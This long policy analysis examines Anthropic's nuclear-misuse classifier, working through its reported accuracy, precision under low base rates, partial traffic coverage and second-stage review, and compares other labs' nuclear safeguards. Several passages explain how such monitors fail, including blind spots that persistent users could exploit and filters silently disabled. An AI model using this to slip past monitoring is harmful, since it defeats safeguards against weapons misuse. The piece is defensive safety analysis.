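When a filter declines a request, the software developer receives the name of a category, though some refusals have none. The late November 2026 copy of Anthropic's instructions for developers, *Refusals and fallback*, lists four specific categories, none of them nuclear, and a fifth called "general harms" for other parts of the company's usage policy. That policy forbids developing nuclear weapons, so a filter could stop a nuclear request under the fifth category.

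Outsiders can conclude only that Anthropic may block some nuclear requests and has not said whether the NNSA classifier is involved. The filters may still cover nuclear weapons as they did for Sonnet 4.5, with only the description changed. Or Anthropic may have dropped nuclear weapons from the filters when it dropped them from the risk categories in its safety policy. The original monitor could be running in either case, since the company would not need to tell users about a program that never interrupts them.

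### What follows a flag

Anthropic has described only in outline what happens after the classifier flags a conversation. The conversation goes to further review, which can include hierarchical summarization, and the company decides whether it is benign. Anthropic has not said when a person reads the conversation, what that person knows about nuclear technology, or whether it tells NNSA about serious cases.

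If the reviewers decide that a user was seeking weapons help, Anthropic can act against the account. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Weapons of Mass Destruction Development*, a third-party record of the company's usage policy, reproduces the rule against developing nuclear weapons. The possible consequences it mentions include throttling, which limits how much an account can use Claude.

Anthropic can also ban the user. It banned 1.45 million accounts for all causes in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). That is nearly 8,000 a day, far too many to investigate each one carefully, so automated systems presumably make most of these decisions. The company doesn't give a figure for nuclear cases, which must be a tiny fraction of the total and would deserve much more attention than a typical ban.

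Anthropic handles its most serious cases through a threat intelligence team. The company's September 2026 report describes operations the team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, in every case Anthropic banned the accounts and strengthened its safeguards, and it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. A confirmed attempt to get help with a nuclear weapon would probably be handled the same way.

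The seven kinds of harm in that report include biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. Anthropic chose the cases as the most notable and novel it had found. A real nuclear weapons project would surely qualify, so the absence of one is some evidence that the company found none in those months. But the report would also leave out such a project if Anthropic had found one and the government had asked it to keep quiet.

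## What the accuracy figures show

In Anthropic's tests on synthetic prompts whose labels NNSA checked, the nuclear classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It classified 96.2 percent of all the prompts correctly. Anthropic called this testing preliminary in August 2025, and no later figures seem to be public.

These results are good for a first test, but they are a much weaker guide to how the classifier performs on Claude's real traffic. The test included few harmless prompts, and harmless conversations vastly outnumber dangerous ones in real traffic.

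### What each figure measures

A classifier can make two mistakes. It can miss a concerning conversation, or it can flag a benign one. The standard measures count these mistakes against different totals:

- Detection rate = concerning conversations flagged ÷ all concerning conversations
- False positive rate = benign conversations flagged ÷ all benign conversations
- Accuracy = correct labels ÷ all labels
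- Precision = concerning conversations flagged ÷ all conversations flagged
- Base rate = concerning conversations ÷ all conversations

The share of harmful conversations a classifier misses is easy to confuse with the share of harmless ones it flags. This classifier missed 5.2 percent of harmful conversations, but Axios first reported that figure as the share of harmless conversations it flagged, and had to correct the story. At that rate, the classifier would flag 52,000 of every million harmless conversations.

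Accuracy, the most publicized of the five figures, is the least useful because it depends on what share of the conversations are concerning. If one conversation in 10,000 is concerning, a program that labels everything benign is 99.99 percent accurate and detects nothing. On Anthropic's test, the same program would have scored about 27 percent.

That 27 percent is the benign share of the test, which follows from the published percentages. Because the classifier flagged no benign prompts, all its errors were missed concerning ones. Those misses were 3.8 percent of all the prompts (100 − 96.2) and 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts (100 − 94.8). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the concerning share:

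0.038 ÷ 0.052 ≈ 0.73

About 73 percent of the prompts were therefore concerning. The text of Anthropic's announcement gives no counts, but FedScoop put the total at more than 300. A test of 300 prompts would have had about 81 benign prompts and 219 concerning ones, of which the classifier would have missed about 11.

The total was probably slightly higher than 300, because 11 misses out of exactly 300 would give an accuracy of 96.3 percent and 12 would give 96.0, but the figure is 96.2. The smallest totals above 300 that fit all the percentages run from 312 to 319, with 12 misses among 229 to 233 concerning prompts. That leaves 79 to 90 benign prompts, so 81 is close enough to work out what conclusions the test can support.

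### How much 81 benign prompts can establish

The classifier made no mistakes on the 81 benign prompts in Anthropic's test, but it may still make them on others. If its true false positive rate were 1 percent, it would have a 99 percent chance of getting each benign prompt right and a 44 percent chance (0.99 to the power of 81) of getting all 81 right.

When *n* trials produce no errors, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how high the true error rate could still be. The limit is about 3/*n* at the usual 95 percent confidence level, which for 81 prompts is 3/81, or about 3.7 percent. A classifier with that false positive rate would make no errors on the 81 prompts only about one time in twenty. The result therefore fits reasonably well with any rate from zero to 3.7 percent but is hard to reconcile with a higher one.

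Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but that conclusion is too strong for so few prompts. The system also wrongly flagged conversations about events in the Middle East, so its false positive rate in real use is above zero.

The 3.7 percent figure is only an upper limit on the false alarm rate. The real rate is probably a good deal lower, though the test cannot show how much lower. If the classifier had flagged one in every 27 harmless nuclear conversations, Anthropic's staff would presumably have noticed, and the company would have had trouble writing that the classifier performed well.

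The rule of three also assumes that the prompts are independent of one another. Anthropic generated its prompts from NNSA's examples, and some may have been variations on the same question. In the extreme case, the prompts might be nine versions each of nine questions, and the classifier might treat all versions of a question alike. The test would then amount to nine trials and could not rule out a false positive rate as high as 28 percent. Anthropic has not disclosed how varied the prompts were.

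The detection rate is better supported because the test included a larger number of concerning prompts. Twelve misses in about 231 prompts are consistent with a true detection rate between roughly 91 and 97 percent. This range also applies only to prompts like those in the test.

### Rare cases in heavy traffic

Anthropic says that nuclear conversations with AI systems are rare but high-stakes. It has not published how many of these conversations Claude has or how many are concerning, so the following example assumes a million conversations, 100 of them concerning, which is a base rate of one in 10,000.

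If 100 of a million conversations are harmful, a classifier with a detection rate of 94.8 percent flags about 95 of them. If its false positive rate is 3.7 percent, it also flags about 37,000 of the 999,900 benign conversations. Precision, the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, is then 95 ÷ 37,095, or roughly one in 390 (0.3 percent). With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the classifier flags only about 1,000 benign conversations, and precision rises to about 9 percent.

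For half its flags to be right, the classifier could make only about 95 false flags in the million, a false positive rate of about 0.0095 percent. By the rule of three, a test would need about 32,000 benign prompts with no errors to establish a rate that low, while Anthropic's test had 81 benign prompts.

The precision also depends heavily on the base rate, as these combinations show:

| Concerning conversations per million | Precision if the false positive rate is 3.7% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
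|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 9% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 49% | 90% |

All nine combinations are compatible with a perfect score on 81 benign prompts, so the published test does not show whether nearly all flags are mistaken or correct.

Low precision wastes reviewers' time and can make them miss real cases. At five minutes per conversation, reading 37,000 flagged conversations would take more than 3,000 hours. If reviewers had time for only 1,000 of them, chosen at random, they could expect to find two or three of the 95 real cases. They would find less than 3 percent of the concerning conversations, even though the classifier's detection rate would still be 94.8 percent.

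The little evidence available suggests that the base rate is very low. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report has no nuclear category, but a review of conversations about biology comes closer to measuring the rate of misuse. After Anthropic found that its bioweapons filters had not been running on contractors' conversations, it had Claude Sonnet 5 reread every message the contractors had sent, in about 133 million exchanges. According to The Next Web, Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful were potentially dual-use.

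After setting aside flags from its own teams and the planned tests, the company found no clear case of misuse among the rest. Sonnet 5 raised only 62 such flags in 133 million exchanges, and its precision on them was still zero or close to it. The contractors were doing assigned work, mostly in short conversations, so they may have been less likely than the public to ask for weapons help. Sonnet 5 could also have missed cases. Still, a nuclear classifier will probably find few real weapons builders.

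### Fewer false flags, and what they cost

A company that has too many false flags can improve the classifier or raise its threshold. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately accepted far too many false flags at first, launching the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Misuse could be catastrophic, and Anthropic wanted to release the model for other work without waiting for a better filter. The classifier had a wide "safety margin", a range of questions it blocked even though they were very likely benign. Blocked questions went to a less capable model.

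Over several weeks, the company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the retrained classifier sent about 85 percent fewer biology questions to the weaker model.

If a similar revision removed 85 percent of the 37,000 false nuclear flags and none of the correct ones, about 5,550 false flags would remain and precision would still be below 2 percent. The biology update also started from a deliberately broad classifier, so the nuclear classifier may have less room for improvement. Anthropic says it verified that the new biology classifier would still generally catch harmful and dual-use research questions, but it gives no detection rate from before or after the change. Without those rates, nobody outside the company can tell whether the update reduced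 false alarms only by distinguishing questions better or partly by missing more of the questions it should catch.

The alternative is to leave the classifier unchanged and have a second program check the conversations it flags. In the example, about one in 390 of the 37,095 flagged conversations is concerning, compared with one in 10,000 of all conversations, so the second program has far fewer harmless conversations to rule out for each real case. If it keeps 90 percent of the real cases and only 1 percent of the false flags, 85 real cases and 370 false flags remain. Precision rises from 0.3 percent to about 19 percent, and the combined detection rate falls from 94.8 percent to about 85 percent.

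Anthropic has published no such figures for the summaries used as the nuclear classifier's second step. It has published some for a different monitor, which also includes a summarization step and looks for bad behavior by AI models that Anthropic employees are using. thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this monitor's second stage reduced false positives about 185-fold, but in two cases also discarded most of the true positives.

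In the nuclear example, a 185-fold reduction would leave about 200 false flags. If the second stage also kept only 40 percent of the real cases flagged by the first, 38 would remain. Precision would rise to 16 percent, which is much better for reviewers, but the whole system would detect 38 percent of concerning conversations instead of 94.8 percent. The published detection rate covers only the first stage, so it overstates what the whole system catches if the second stage clears any real cases.

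thezvi is less worried about losing true positives at random than about losing them in a predictable pattern. This concern applies to the nuclear classifier too. A second step that randomly loses half the flags will probably still catch a persistent user, while one that always clears a particular kind of conversation will never catch a user who has only that kind.

### Misses, and people who try more than once

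A detection rate of 94.8 percent means the classifier misses about one concerning conversation in 19. How much this matters depends on whether Anthropic wants to prevent every dangerous answer or to find the person asking.

Suppose the classifier has a 5.2 percent chance of missing each concerning conversation, independently of the others. The chance that it catches all of *n* such conversations is 0.948 to the power *n*. For 13 conversations this is almost exactly one half, so a user has an even chance of getting at least one past the classifier. That is a poor result for a safeguard meant to block every dangerous answer, although the user would also have to get past Claude's training to refuse.

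The same arithmetic is very favorable for a monitor, which only has to flag a user once. The classifier would miss two conversations in a row about 0.3 percent of the time, and three in a row about 0.014 percent of the time, or one in 7,000. It would almost certainly flag someone who had 13 such conversations, most likely on the first. Anthropic described the nuclear classifier as a monitor at its launch, so a 5.2 percent miss rate is less of a problem than it would be in a blocking filter.

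Both calculations assume that the misses are independent, which is almost certainly false. One person's questions tend to be about the same project and in the same style. If the classifier misses one concerning question, it will probably miss the next for the same reason.

If 100 people each have 20 concerning conversations and the classifier's misses are independent, about 66 of them get at least one conversation past it, but it flags everyone at least once. If instead the classifier has a blind spot that covers everything five of them ask, and it never misses the other 95, it still detects 95 percent of the conversations, almost the same rate as before. But it never flags those five people, even after 200 conversations each.

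The published figures don't show how the 12 or so missed prompts were distributed across subjects. They could have been scattered across many subjects, or they could have been 12 of the 15 prompts on a single one. In that case, the classifier would have detected only 20 percent of the prompts on that subject and every prompt on the others. NNSA and Anthropic presumably know which it was. They could publish the lowest detection rate for any subject on the list without naming the subject, although each subject would need enough prompts for its rate to be meaningful.

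False flags add up for individual users in the same way. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, a reactor engineer who had 200 benign nuclear conversations in a year would have an 87 percent chance of at least one flag if the errors were independent. At 0.1 percent, the chance would be 18 percent. In practice, some engineers would probably never get a flag, while others whose specialty resembles an indicator would get one every week. This limits how much time reviewers can save by starting with the accounts that have the most flags, because these specialists would rank near the top along with persistent weapons seekers.

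### The effect of monitoring only some conversations

The test results apply only to conversations that the classifier examines. At its launch it was monitoring an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. If Anthropic chooses conversations at random, the chance of flagging any one concerning conversation is:

share of traffic monitored × detection rate

The chance of detecting a harmful conversation is 94.8 percent if Anthropic monitors all traffic, 47.4 percent if it monitors half, about 9.5 percent at a tenth and about 0.9 percent at a hundredth. Improving the classifier makes little difference when coverage is low. At one-tenth coverage, a perfect detector would raise the chance from 9.5 to 10 percent, while doubling the coverage would raise it to 19 percent.

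Precision stays the same, because random sampling reduces true and false flags by the same proportion. In the example with a million conversations, monitoring a tenth of them would produce about 3,700 false flags and 9 or 10 correct ones, which leaves fewer to review. An operator could therefore be satisfied with a classifier's precision in a small trial and still miss nearly all the real cases.

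Someone who has many concerning conversations is more likely to be flagged at least once, which partly makes up for low coverage, provided that Anthropic samples conversations and not accounts. If misses are independent, the classifier has about an 86 percent chance of flagging someone at least once over 20 concerning conversations when it checks a tenth of all conversations, but only about a 17 percent chance when it checks a hundredth.

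A company's filters can also cover fewer conversations than it believes. In the biology case, The Next Web reported, a setting meant for internal use switched off both blocking and logging for about 50,000 people, so for eleven months the filters' detection rate on those conversations was zero. Accuracy tests on synthetic prompts could not have revealed the fault, because the filters would have worked normally on any prompt they received. Because of the discovery, Anthropic considers it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about.

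### From invented prompts to real users

Anthropic says its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. Classifiers mostly make mistakes on borderline cases, so tests on clear examples tend to understate the rates of both false positives and false negatives. Anthropic reports that the classifier "still performed well" on real conversations, but it doesn't give any rates.

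The false positive rate in real use depends on the mix of harmless conversations the classifier sees. Suppose 99 percent of harmless nuclear conversations are easy to recognize, and the classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 of those. The other 1 percent resemble weapons work, and it wrongly flags one in 20. In a million harmless conversations, it would make about 99 false flags on the easy ones and 500 on the difficult ones, for a false positive rate of about 0.06 percent. A test with only easy prompts would give a rate of 0.01 percent. If a news event raised the difficult share from 1 to 5 percent, the same classifier would make about 2,600 false flags per million conversations.

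Anthropic could help outsiders estimate the false positive rate much better by publishing the share of all nuclear conversations that the classifier flags. Since almost all of these conversations are benign, this share is very close to the false positive rate. For example, if the classifier flagged 500 of a million nuclear conversations, its false positive rate could not be much above 0.05 percent, even if every flag were wrong. The company would need another program to count the nuclear conversations, but no weapons specialist would have to read them. Cunningham and colleagues published a flag rate like this when they tried a later version of the Constitutional Classifiers on real traffic.

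Precision is almost as easy to measure, if the reviewers correctly decide whether each flagged conversation is benign. Anthropic already uses people and programs to make that decision. A table of how many conversations the classifier flagged, how many were cleared using the summaries and how many the reviewers confirmed would show how the whole system performs without revealing any indicators.

Misses are much harder to count, because nobody reviews the conversations that the classifier passes. In the running example, about five concerning conversations remain among more than 960,000 unflagged ones. Someone who read 1,000 of these at random would have about a half percent chance of finding even one. Reviewers could do better by reading conversations that scored just below the threshold, but this would not reveal cases that the classifier scored very low.

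A more practical method is to plant known cases in live traffic and count how many the classifier finds. Anthropic's red teamers did this by accident when they tested Claude without knowing that the nuclear classifier was running. If the company did it deliberately, with conversations that NNSA's specialists had written and mixed into ordinary traffic, it could measure the detection rate of the entire system, including the effects of gaps in coverage, the second review and the people who make the final decision. The test would run under real conditions, although the prompts would still be invented.

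The nuclear classifier's 94.8 percent detection rate does not measure its chance of catching a capable adversary. The rate is an average over prompts chosen in advance, while an adversary would choose questions to avoid detection. US and UK government testers found weaknesses in several versions of Anthropic's other classifiers, which Anthropic says it fixed by patching or redesigning its safeguards. No comparable test of the nuclear classifier is public.

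For people trying to evade the classifier, the effort needed to succeed is more informative than a percentage. Anthropic and NNSA could report how many skilled testers tried to hold a concerning conversation without being flagged, how long they worked and how many succeeded. If ten testers each spent 40 hours and all failed, that would be decent evidence that a casual user would fail too. But at 95% confidence, the result would still be compatible with a success rate of about a quarter among equally skilled people. A state's weapons program could also spend more than 40 hours.

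## Sharing the method, and the models it does not reach

A user whom Anthropic bans can immediately switch to another company's assistant, so the classifier's value depends partly on what other companies do. When Anthropic announced the classifier, it promised to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum and said it hoped the partnership could be "a blueprint that any AI developer can use". Matthew Gault reported in WIRED that Anthropic was offering the classifier itself to any AI company that wanted it. That is a much bigger offer, because a company with only a blueprint would still have to build its own classifier.

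### Four things to share

Anthropic has published an outline of its approach that competitors can copy. The blueprint is meant for developers who work "in partnership with NNSA", so a company that copied every step would still need the agency to give it a list and check its results. NNSA's staff time would limit how many companies the agency could help, and a developer in China would almost certainly be unable to get that help.

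NNSA owns the indicator list and controls who sees it, so Anthropic presumably can't share it without permission. If the list is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, the category that seems to fit it best, each new company would need its own formal agreement with the government. Giving the list to more companies would also increase the risk of a leak.

Sharing the test prompts might bring the most benefit for the least effort. Another company could run its own classifier on the 300 or so prompts in an afternoon and compare its detection rate with Anthropic's 94.8 percent. However, the labels are sensitive, and the prompts would no longer be a useful test once a company revised its classifier to pass them. NNSA could avoid both problems by keeping a set of prompts to itself and scoring each company's classifier on it.

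The classifier is the hardest of the four to hand over. If it is a specially trained Claude model, a copy would give a competitor the parameters of an Anthropic model. If it is a set of instructions for a general-purpose model, the instructions presumably contain much of NNSA's list. Someone who stole a copy could also study what it flags without being noticed. Anthropic could keep the classifier on its own computers and let other companies send conversations to it, but those companies would be giving their users' chats to a competitor. They would also have to choose their own threshold, because one that suits Claude's traffic might flag far too many conversations elsewhere.

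### The Forum's nuclear workstream

It is unclear whether Anthropic has shared more with the Frontier Model Forum than it has published. The Forum's research update on nuclear security, dated January 30, 2026, came five months after Anthropic's promise and does not mention the NNSA classifier. This is only weak evidence that nothing was shared, because the update was about theft and sabotage at nuclear sites, while the classifier is meant to detect weapons development.

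The update came from a standing group at the Frontier Model Forum. According to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the group wants AI companies to reach a shared understanding of how someone might misuse a model in the nuclear field, how to test for it, and what safeguards to use. It draws on staff from the Forum's member companies and outside specialists in nuclear security, nonproliferation and disarmament, but the page does not list who takes part. The only entry under the page's "Newsroom" heading is the Axios article on Anthropic's classifier. The Forum evidently considers the classifier relevant to the group's work, but the link does not show that other members received anything.

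The Frontier Model Forum releases the group's material only after domain experts have reviewed it, citing "information and attention hazards". An information hazard is the harm a published fact could do, while an attention hazard is the harm of drawing people's interest to a dangerous idea, even without details.

The rule makes sense for a paper on how a terrorist might use a chatbot. It is less obvious why the rule should keep the public from learning how many members run a nuclear classifier, since that number contains no information about weapons. Whether to name the companies is harder to decide, because a would-be weapons builder would then know which assistants to avoid. A company that monitors without announcing it may catch people who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. If a member says nothing, outsiders can't tell whether it has adopted Anthropic's approach, built its own classifier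 or done neither.

The Frontier Model Forum says it also plans shared tests that measure nuclear security capabilities without using sensitive or classified information. Companies without an NNSA agreement could use them. For weapons design, these tests would have the same limitation as OpenAI's unclassified tests of o1.

In biology the Forum has gone further by coordinating and partly paying for a randomized trial, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In the trial, Panoplia Laboratories compared how novices with AI models and novices with only the internet performed in a real laboratory. Nobody can run the full nuclear equivalent, because it would mean giving volunteers weapons-usable material. Evidence about nuclear uplift therefore has to come mostly from what models write, which makes the choice of judges more important.

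### What Google has tested

Google treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as one category of severe risk. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" for them. A model reaches this level if, without safeguards, it would give people with low to medium resources enough help to increase expected harm "at severe scale". In April 2026 Google added a lower level for attacks that would be significant but not severe. Neither level is specific to nuclear weapons.

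Google has published more about testing its models for nuclear misuse than OpenAI has since its o1 tests. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, experts wrote detailed misuse scenarios and divided each into stages. For each stage, they had a short summary of what a person could find using only the internet. They then tried to get Gemini to give answers that would help the person more than the internet did.

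In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, Gemini's answers lacked usable detail or contained incorrect steps. Its nuclear answers were "generally accurate and actionable", but added little to what was already on the web. Google concluded that the model offered minimal uplift in all four fields.

That conclusion depends heavily on the internet baseline. If an expert writes the summary, it may include facts that an ordinary searcher would take weeks to find or would not recognize as important. Gemini's answer would then seem to add nothing, even though it saved the searcher weeks. Google counted saved time as a benefit in the other three fields. The nuclear finding supports Heidy Khlaaf's view that models mostly repeat public information, but it also suggests that a model can do so accurately enough to be useful, as Oliver Stephenson feared.

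Google also had outside testers assess radiological and nuclear risk. They rated Gemini's potential for malicious misuse "moderate", the second of four grades from minimal to catastrophic, and found its answers too incomplete to give significant uplift. Google does not name the testers or say whether any of them worked for a government.

An earlier Google model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the company's early-warning threshold for CBRN risk. Gemini 3 Pro did not, but Google had revised its method between the two assessments to focus on expected real-world harm, so the results do not show that the newer model was less dangerous. Google kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution. The possible safeguards in its 2026 framework include monitoring, action against accounts and identity checks, but not a nuclear classifier.

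### OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI has two policies that treat nuclear weapons differently. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological risk to its "research categories", which *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines as areas that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a blog commentary that criticizes much of the new policy, accepts this change because it considers biology by far the largest of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

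On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new AI laws. It again covers nuclear weapons, as part of CBRN, but the company says it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats. OpenAI cites the usual obstacles, secret knowledge and scarce material, and adds that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

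The policy sorts models into three tiers by how much they could help with a weapon. The second tier covers helping novices make known biological or chemical threats. The third covers new threats, and the examples given are biological. A model could become much better at nuclear weapons questions without clearly reaching either tier. OpenAI says it will keep researching the subject and will "engage with national security stakeholders" on how to assess it, but does not name NNSA or any other agency.

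OpenAI already has the kind of software a nuclear classifier would need. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a biology safeguard with two stages. A fast classifier detects whether content is about biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model compares the content with a written taxonomy that separates weaponization, high-risk research and general science, and determines whether the user may see the answer. The system covers all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models and checks user messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. By contrast, Anthropic launched its nuclear classifier on only part of Claude's traffic, and only to flag conversations.

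The first stage would be easy to adapt, because recognizing that a conversation is about nuclear technology takes no secret knowledge. The second stage would need a nuclear taxonomy, and NNSA's indicator list is roughly one. So the list and NNSA's corrections would probably be more useful to OpenAI than a copy of Anthropic's program.

OpenAI has also developed a response between flagging and blocking. It trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, so that it can make the model more cautious about a wider range of dual-use subjects with users it has flagged as potentially high risk (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)). A nuclear flag could in principle trigger the same change, which would disrupt an innocent engineer less than a ban.

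xAI, which makes the assistant Grok, has given the clearest argument for not testing. In xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company wrote that it did not evaluate radiological or nuclear capabilities, because existing efforts against nuclear proliferation were strong enough to keep the risk low. A month later, in xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), it described training that model to refuse requests that would make CBRN weapons easier to develop. xAI was therefore training Grok to withhold nuclear help without measuring how much Grok could give.

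This argument is reasonable but incomplete. A monitor could let the authorities identify people who have been asking a chatbot for help, which controls on nuclear material do not do.

By April 2026 xAI was again describing CBRN weapons as a risk that models can increase. But the weapons tests in its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) cover only biology and chemistry, as do the filters it added for restricted knowledge. xAI says it focused especially on biological weapons because they probably have the greatest potential scale of harm.

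| Company | Status of nuclear risk | Relevant classifiers or filters | Who helps with nuclear testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not among the four catastrophic risks in its February 2026 report | Nuclear classifier, announced August 2025 | NNSA |
| Google | Part of a tracked CBRN category | Monitoring in general, none specific to nuclear weapons | Unnamed outside testers |
| OpenAI | Research category in one policy, part of CBRN in the other | Real-time classifiers for biology | No agency named in its 2026 governance framework |
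| xAI | Part of CBRN, but not measured for Grok 4.20 | Input filters for biology and chemistry | None named for Grok 4.20 |

Anthropic has a nuclear classifier but no longer lists nuclear weapons among its catastrophic risks, while Google and OpenAI list them without describing a nuclear classifier. A company's list of risks therefore doesn't reliably show which safeguards it uses. Neither OpenAI's governance framework nor the Grok 4.20 card mentions Anthropic's classifier, so neither provides evidence that the method has spread. But a company that had adopted the method might prefer not to announce it.

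### What AI laws ask for

OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. The framework is therefore good evidence of how a large developer understands its legal duties on nuclear misuse.

The duties it describes are mostly procedural. OpenAI must publish a framework, assess severe risks, document its results and report certain incidents. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A nuclear explosion in a city would far exceed both thresholds. Yet OpenAI believes it can meet these requirements while leaving the main nuclear question to future research. If it is right, neither set of rules requires a company to build a nuclear classifier or to let NNSA test its models.

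A regulator does not have to accept a company's view of its own duties, and could decide that a promise of more research is not enough. But the regulator would then have to explain what a private company should do about a subject it cannot fully study without classified information. Requiring a classifier might not help, because the company could comply by building a poor one from public textbooks.

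The laws may do more to make companies explain their decisions. OpenAI commits to reviewing the framework at least once a year and to publishing material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days, so the public should be able to read why if it dropped nuclear weapons from the framework.

### Whether determined users just go elsewhere

Because the safeguard is voluntary, someone who really wants a weapon can switch to an assistant that nobody monitors. By this argument, the classifier mostly inconveniences students and engineers, who stay with the assistant they know and occasionally get flagged.

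Google writes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless companies apply them broadly, and that its own would reduce risk effectively for society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. But its framework could make broad protection harder to achieve, because it lets Google consider what other public models can do when deciding whether to release its own. Google reasons that if a similar model with weak safeguards is already available, its own release probably adds little risk.

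That reasoning is sound for a single release but can go wrong when several companies use it. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models with no nuclear safeguards. Each can truthfully say that adding a safeguard would change little because the other two models would still have none, even though adding safeguards to all three would change a lot. An industry body such as the Forum is supposed to solve this kind of problem, which is a reason for it to report how many members have acted.

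One reply is that a filter buys time even if users can go elsewhere, because the alternatives are worse. For example, open-weight models did much worse than GPT-6 Astra on the TheoPhysEval physics problems. If unprotected models were nine months behind protected ones, a filter that worked on every protected model would keep each new ability from weapons builders for about nine months.

The delay helps less for nuclear weapons than it might in a field like hacking, where defenders can use the time to fix the weaknesses a new model finds. The physics of a simple bomb has not changed since 1945. Once a particular group can get the information it needs from an unprotected model, its delay is over, even if the protected models keep improving. Nine months is also short compared with the years a state usually spends on a weapons program.

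Broad adoption would also leave fewer capable models without a classifier for people seeking help with nuclear weapons. People with little technical skill would benefit most from a model's knowledge, but they may not know how to find and run an unprotected one. That obstacle could disappear quickly if someone made even one capable, unprotected model easy to use.

The early-warning reply is stronger, because someone who tries several assistants is more likely to reach a monitored one. If only one of six popular assistants has a nuclear monitor that examines every conversation and flags every weapons request, someone who tries three of the six at random has a 50 percent chance of choosing the monitored one. If two of the six have monitors, the chance of choosing at least one of them rises to 80 percent, and with three it is 95 percent. This works even if the person gets no useful answer, and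 a monitor that only flags gives them no sign that they have been flagged.

People don't choose AI models at random. Because Anthropic announced its monitor, a careful weapons builder could avoid Claude. But publicity does not deter everyone. The group in Yemen used Claude for missile work even though Anthropic had published reports on the misuse it found. People may also start by asking idle questions of whatever assistant they already have, before they think they have anything to hide.

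If Anthropic bans a flagged user and tells nobody, that person can start again elsewhere with a clean record. In a nuclear case, warning the authorities and other companies might do more good than the ban.

### Open-weight models

None of this works on an open-weight model that people run on their own machines, because their conversations never reach the developer. The developer could publish a classifier with the model, but users control the software and can leave the classifier out.

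Google warns that releasing a model's parameters may let people remove any safeguard, whether it is deployed with the model, like a classifier, or trained into it, like refusals. The developer also can't recall the copies once people have them. A company that discovers a gap in a hosted classifier can fix it for every user that day, while an open-weight developer can only publish a safer version, which people may choose not to use.

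Google's framework nevertheless allows the company to release the parameters of a model that has reached a critical level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. Universities and small companies benefit from such releases because they can study and adapt the models without permission. But the policy means that even a developer that takes CBRN risk seriously has not ruled out publishing a model whose use no classifier can monitor.

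Many people who use open-weight models do so through a company that runs the model for them, because large models need expensive hardware. Those companies can run a classifier as Anthropic does. They could be the next candidates for NNSA's list, although some are small firms without staff to review flags, and a user who encountered monitoring at one company could switch to another. When people run a model on their own hardware, the remaining safeguard is that the model never learned the dangerous material.

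### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer could try to produce such a model by filtering its training data. Before training begins, a program removes documents that would help someone make a weapon. This safeguard still works after someone downloads the model, because it does not depend on refusal behavior or a separate program that they could remove. Someone could train the missing knowledge back in, but they would need the removed documents.

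Companies already filter training data for other reasons. OpenAI, for instance, uses safety classifiers to help keep sexual material involving minors out of its models. It is less clear whether filtering can reduce the most serious risks. The Frontier Model Forum lists removing information from models as a possible nuclear safeguard and says it "shows promise", but that its effectiveness "continues to be an open research question".

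One difficulty is that a filter works best on obscure facts and worst on those that many documents repeat. Suppose it finds 95 percent of dangerous documents, about the rate of Anthropic's classifier on its test prompts. It then has a 95 percent chance of removing a fact that appears in one document, but only about a 36 percent chance (0.95^20) of removing every copy of a fact that appears in 20, if its mistakes are independent. The real result could be better, because a model may not learn a fact that appears only once in its training data.

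Mistakenly removing documents from training data matters less than falsely flagging live conversations, as long as the removals are spread across many subjects. A filter that wrongly removed one document in a thousand from a collection of a billion would then discard a million harmless ones with little effect on the model. But the mistakes would be concentrated in reactor physics, fuel chemistry and isotope production, so the model could become noticeably worse at the civilian work that NNSA wanted the classifier to leave alone.

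A capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed, much as the best agents in TheoPhysEval adapted published methods to new problems. A filter that removed papers on weapons would still have to leave in the physics they were based on, because removing it would ruin the model for science. Information that comes from measurements would be much harder to reconstruct, so filtering is more promising for data than for theory.

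Web search weakens the protection further. A model that never read a document in training can still find it online when a user asks a question, or the user can paste it in. The filtered model still lacks background knowledge, but it has the text. The Forum also suggests limiting how much sensitive information is public, which would help, but not with documents that people have already copied.

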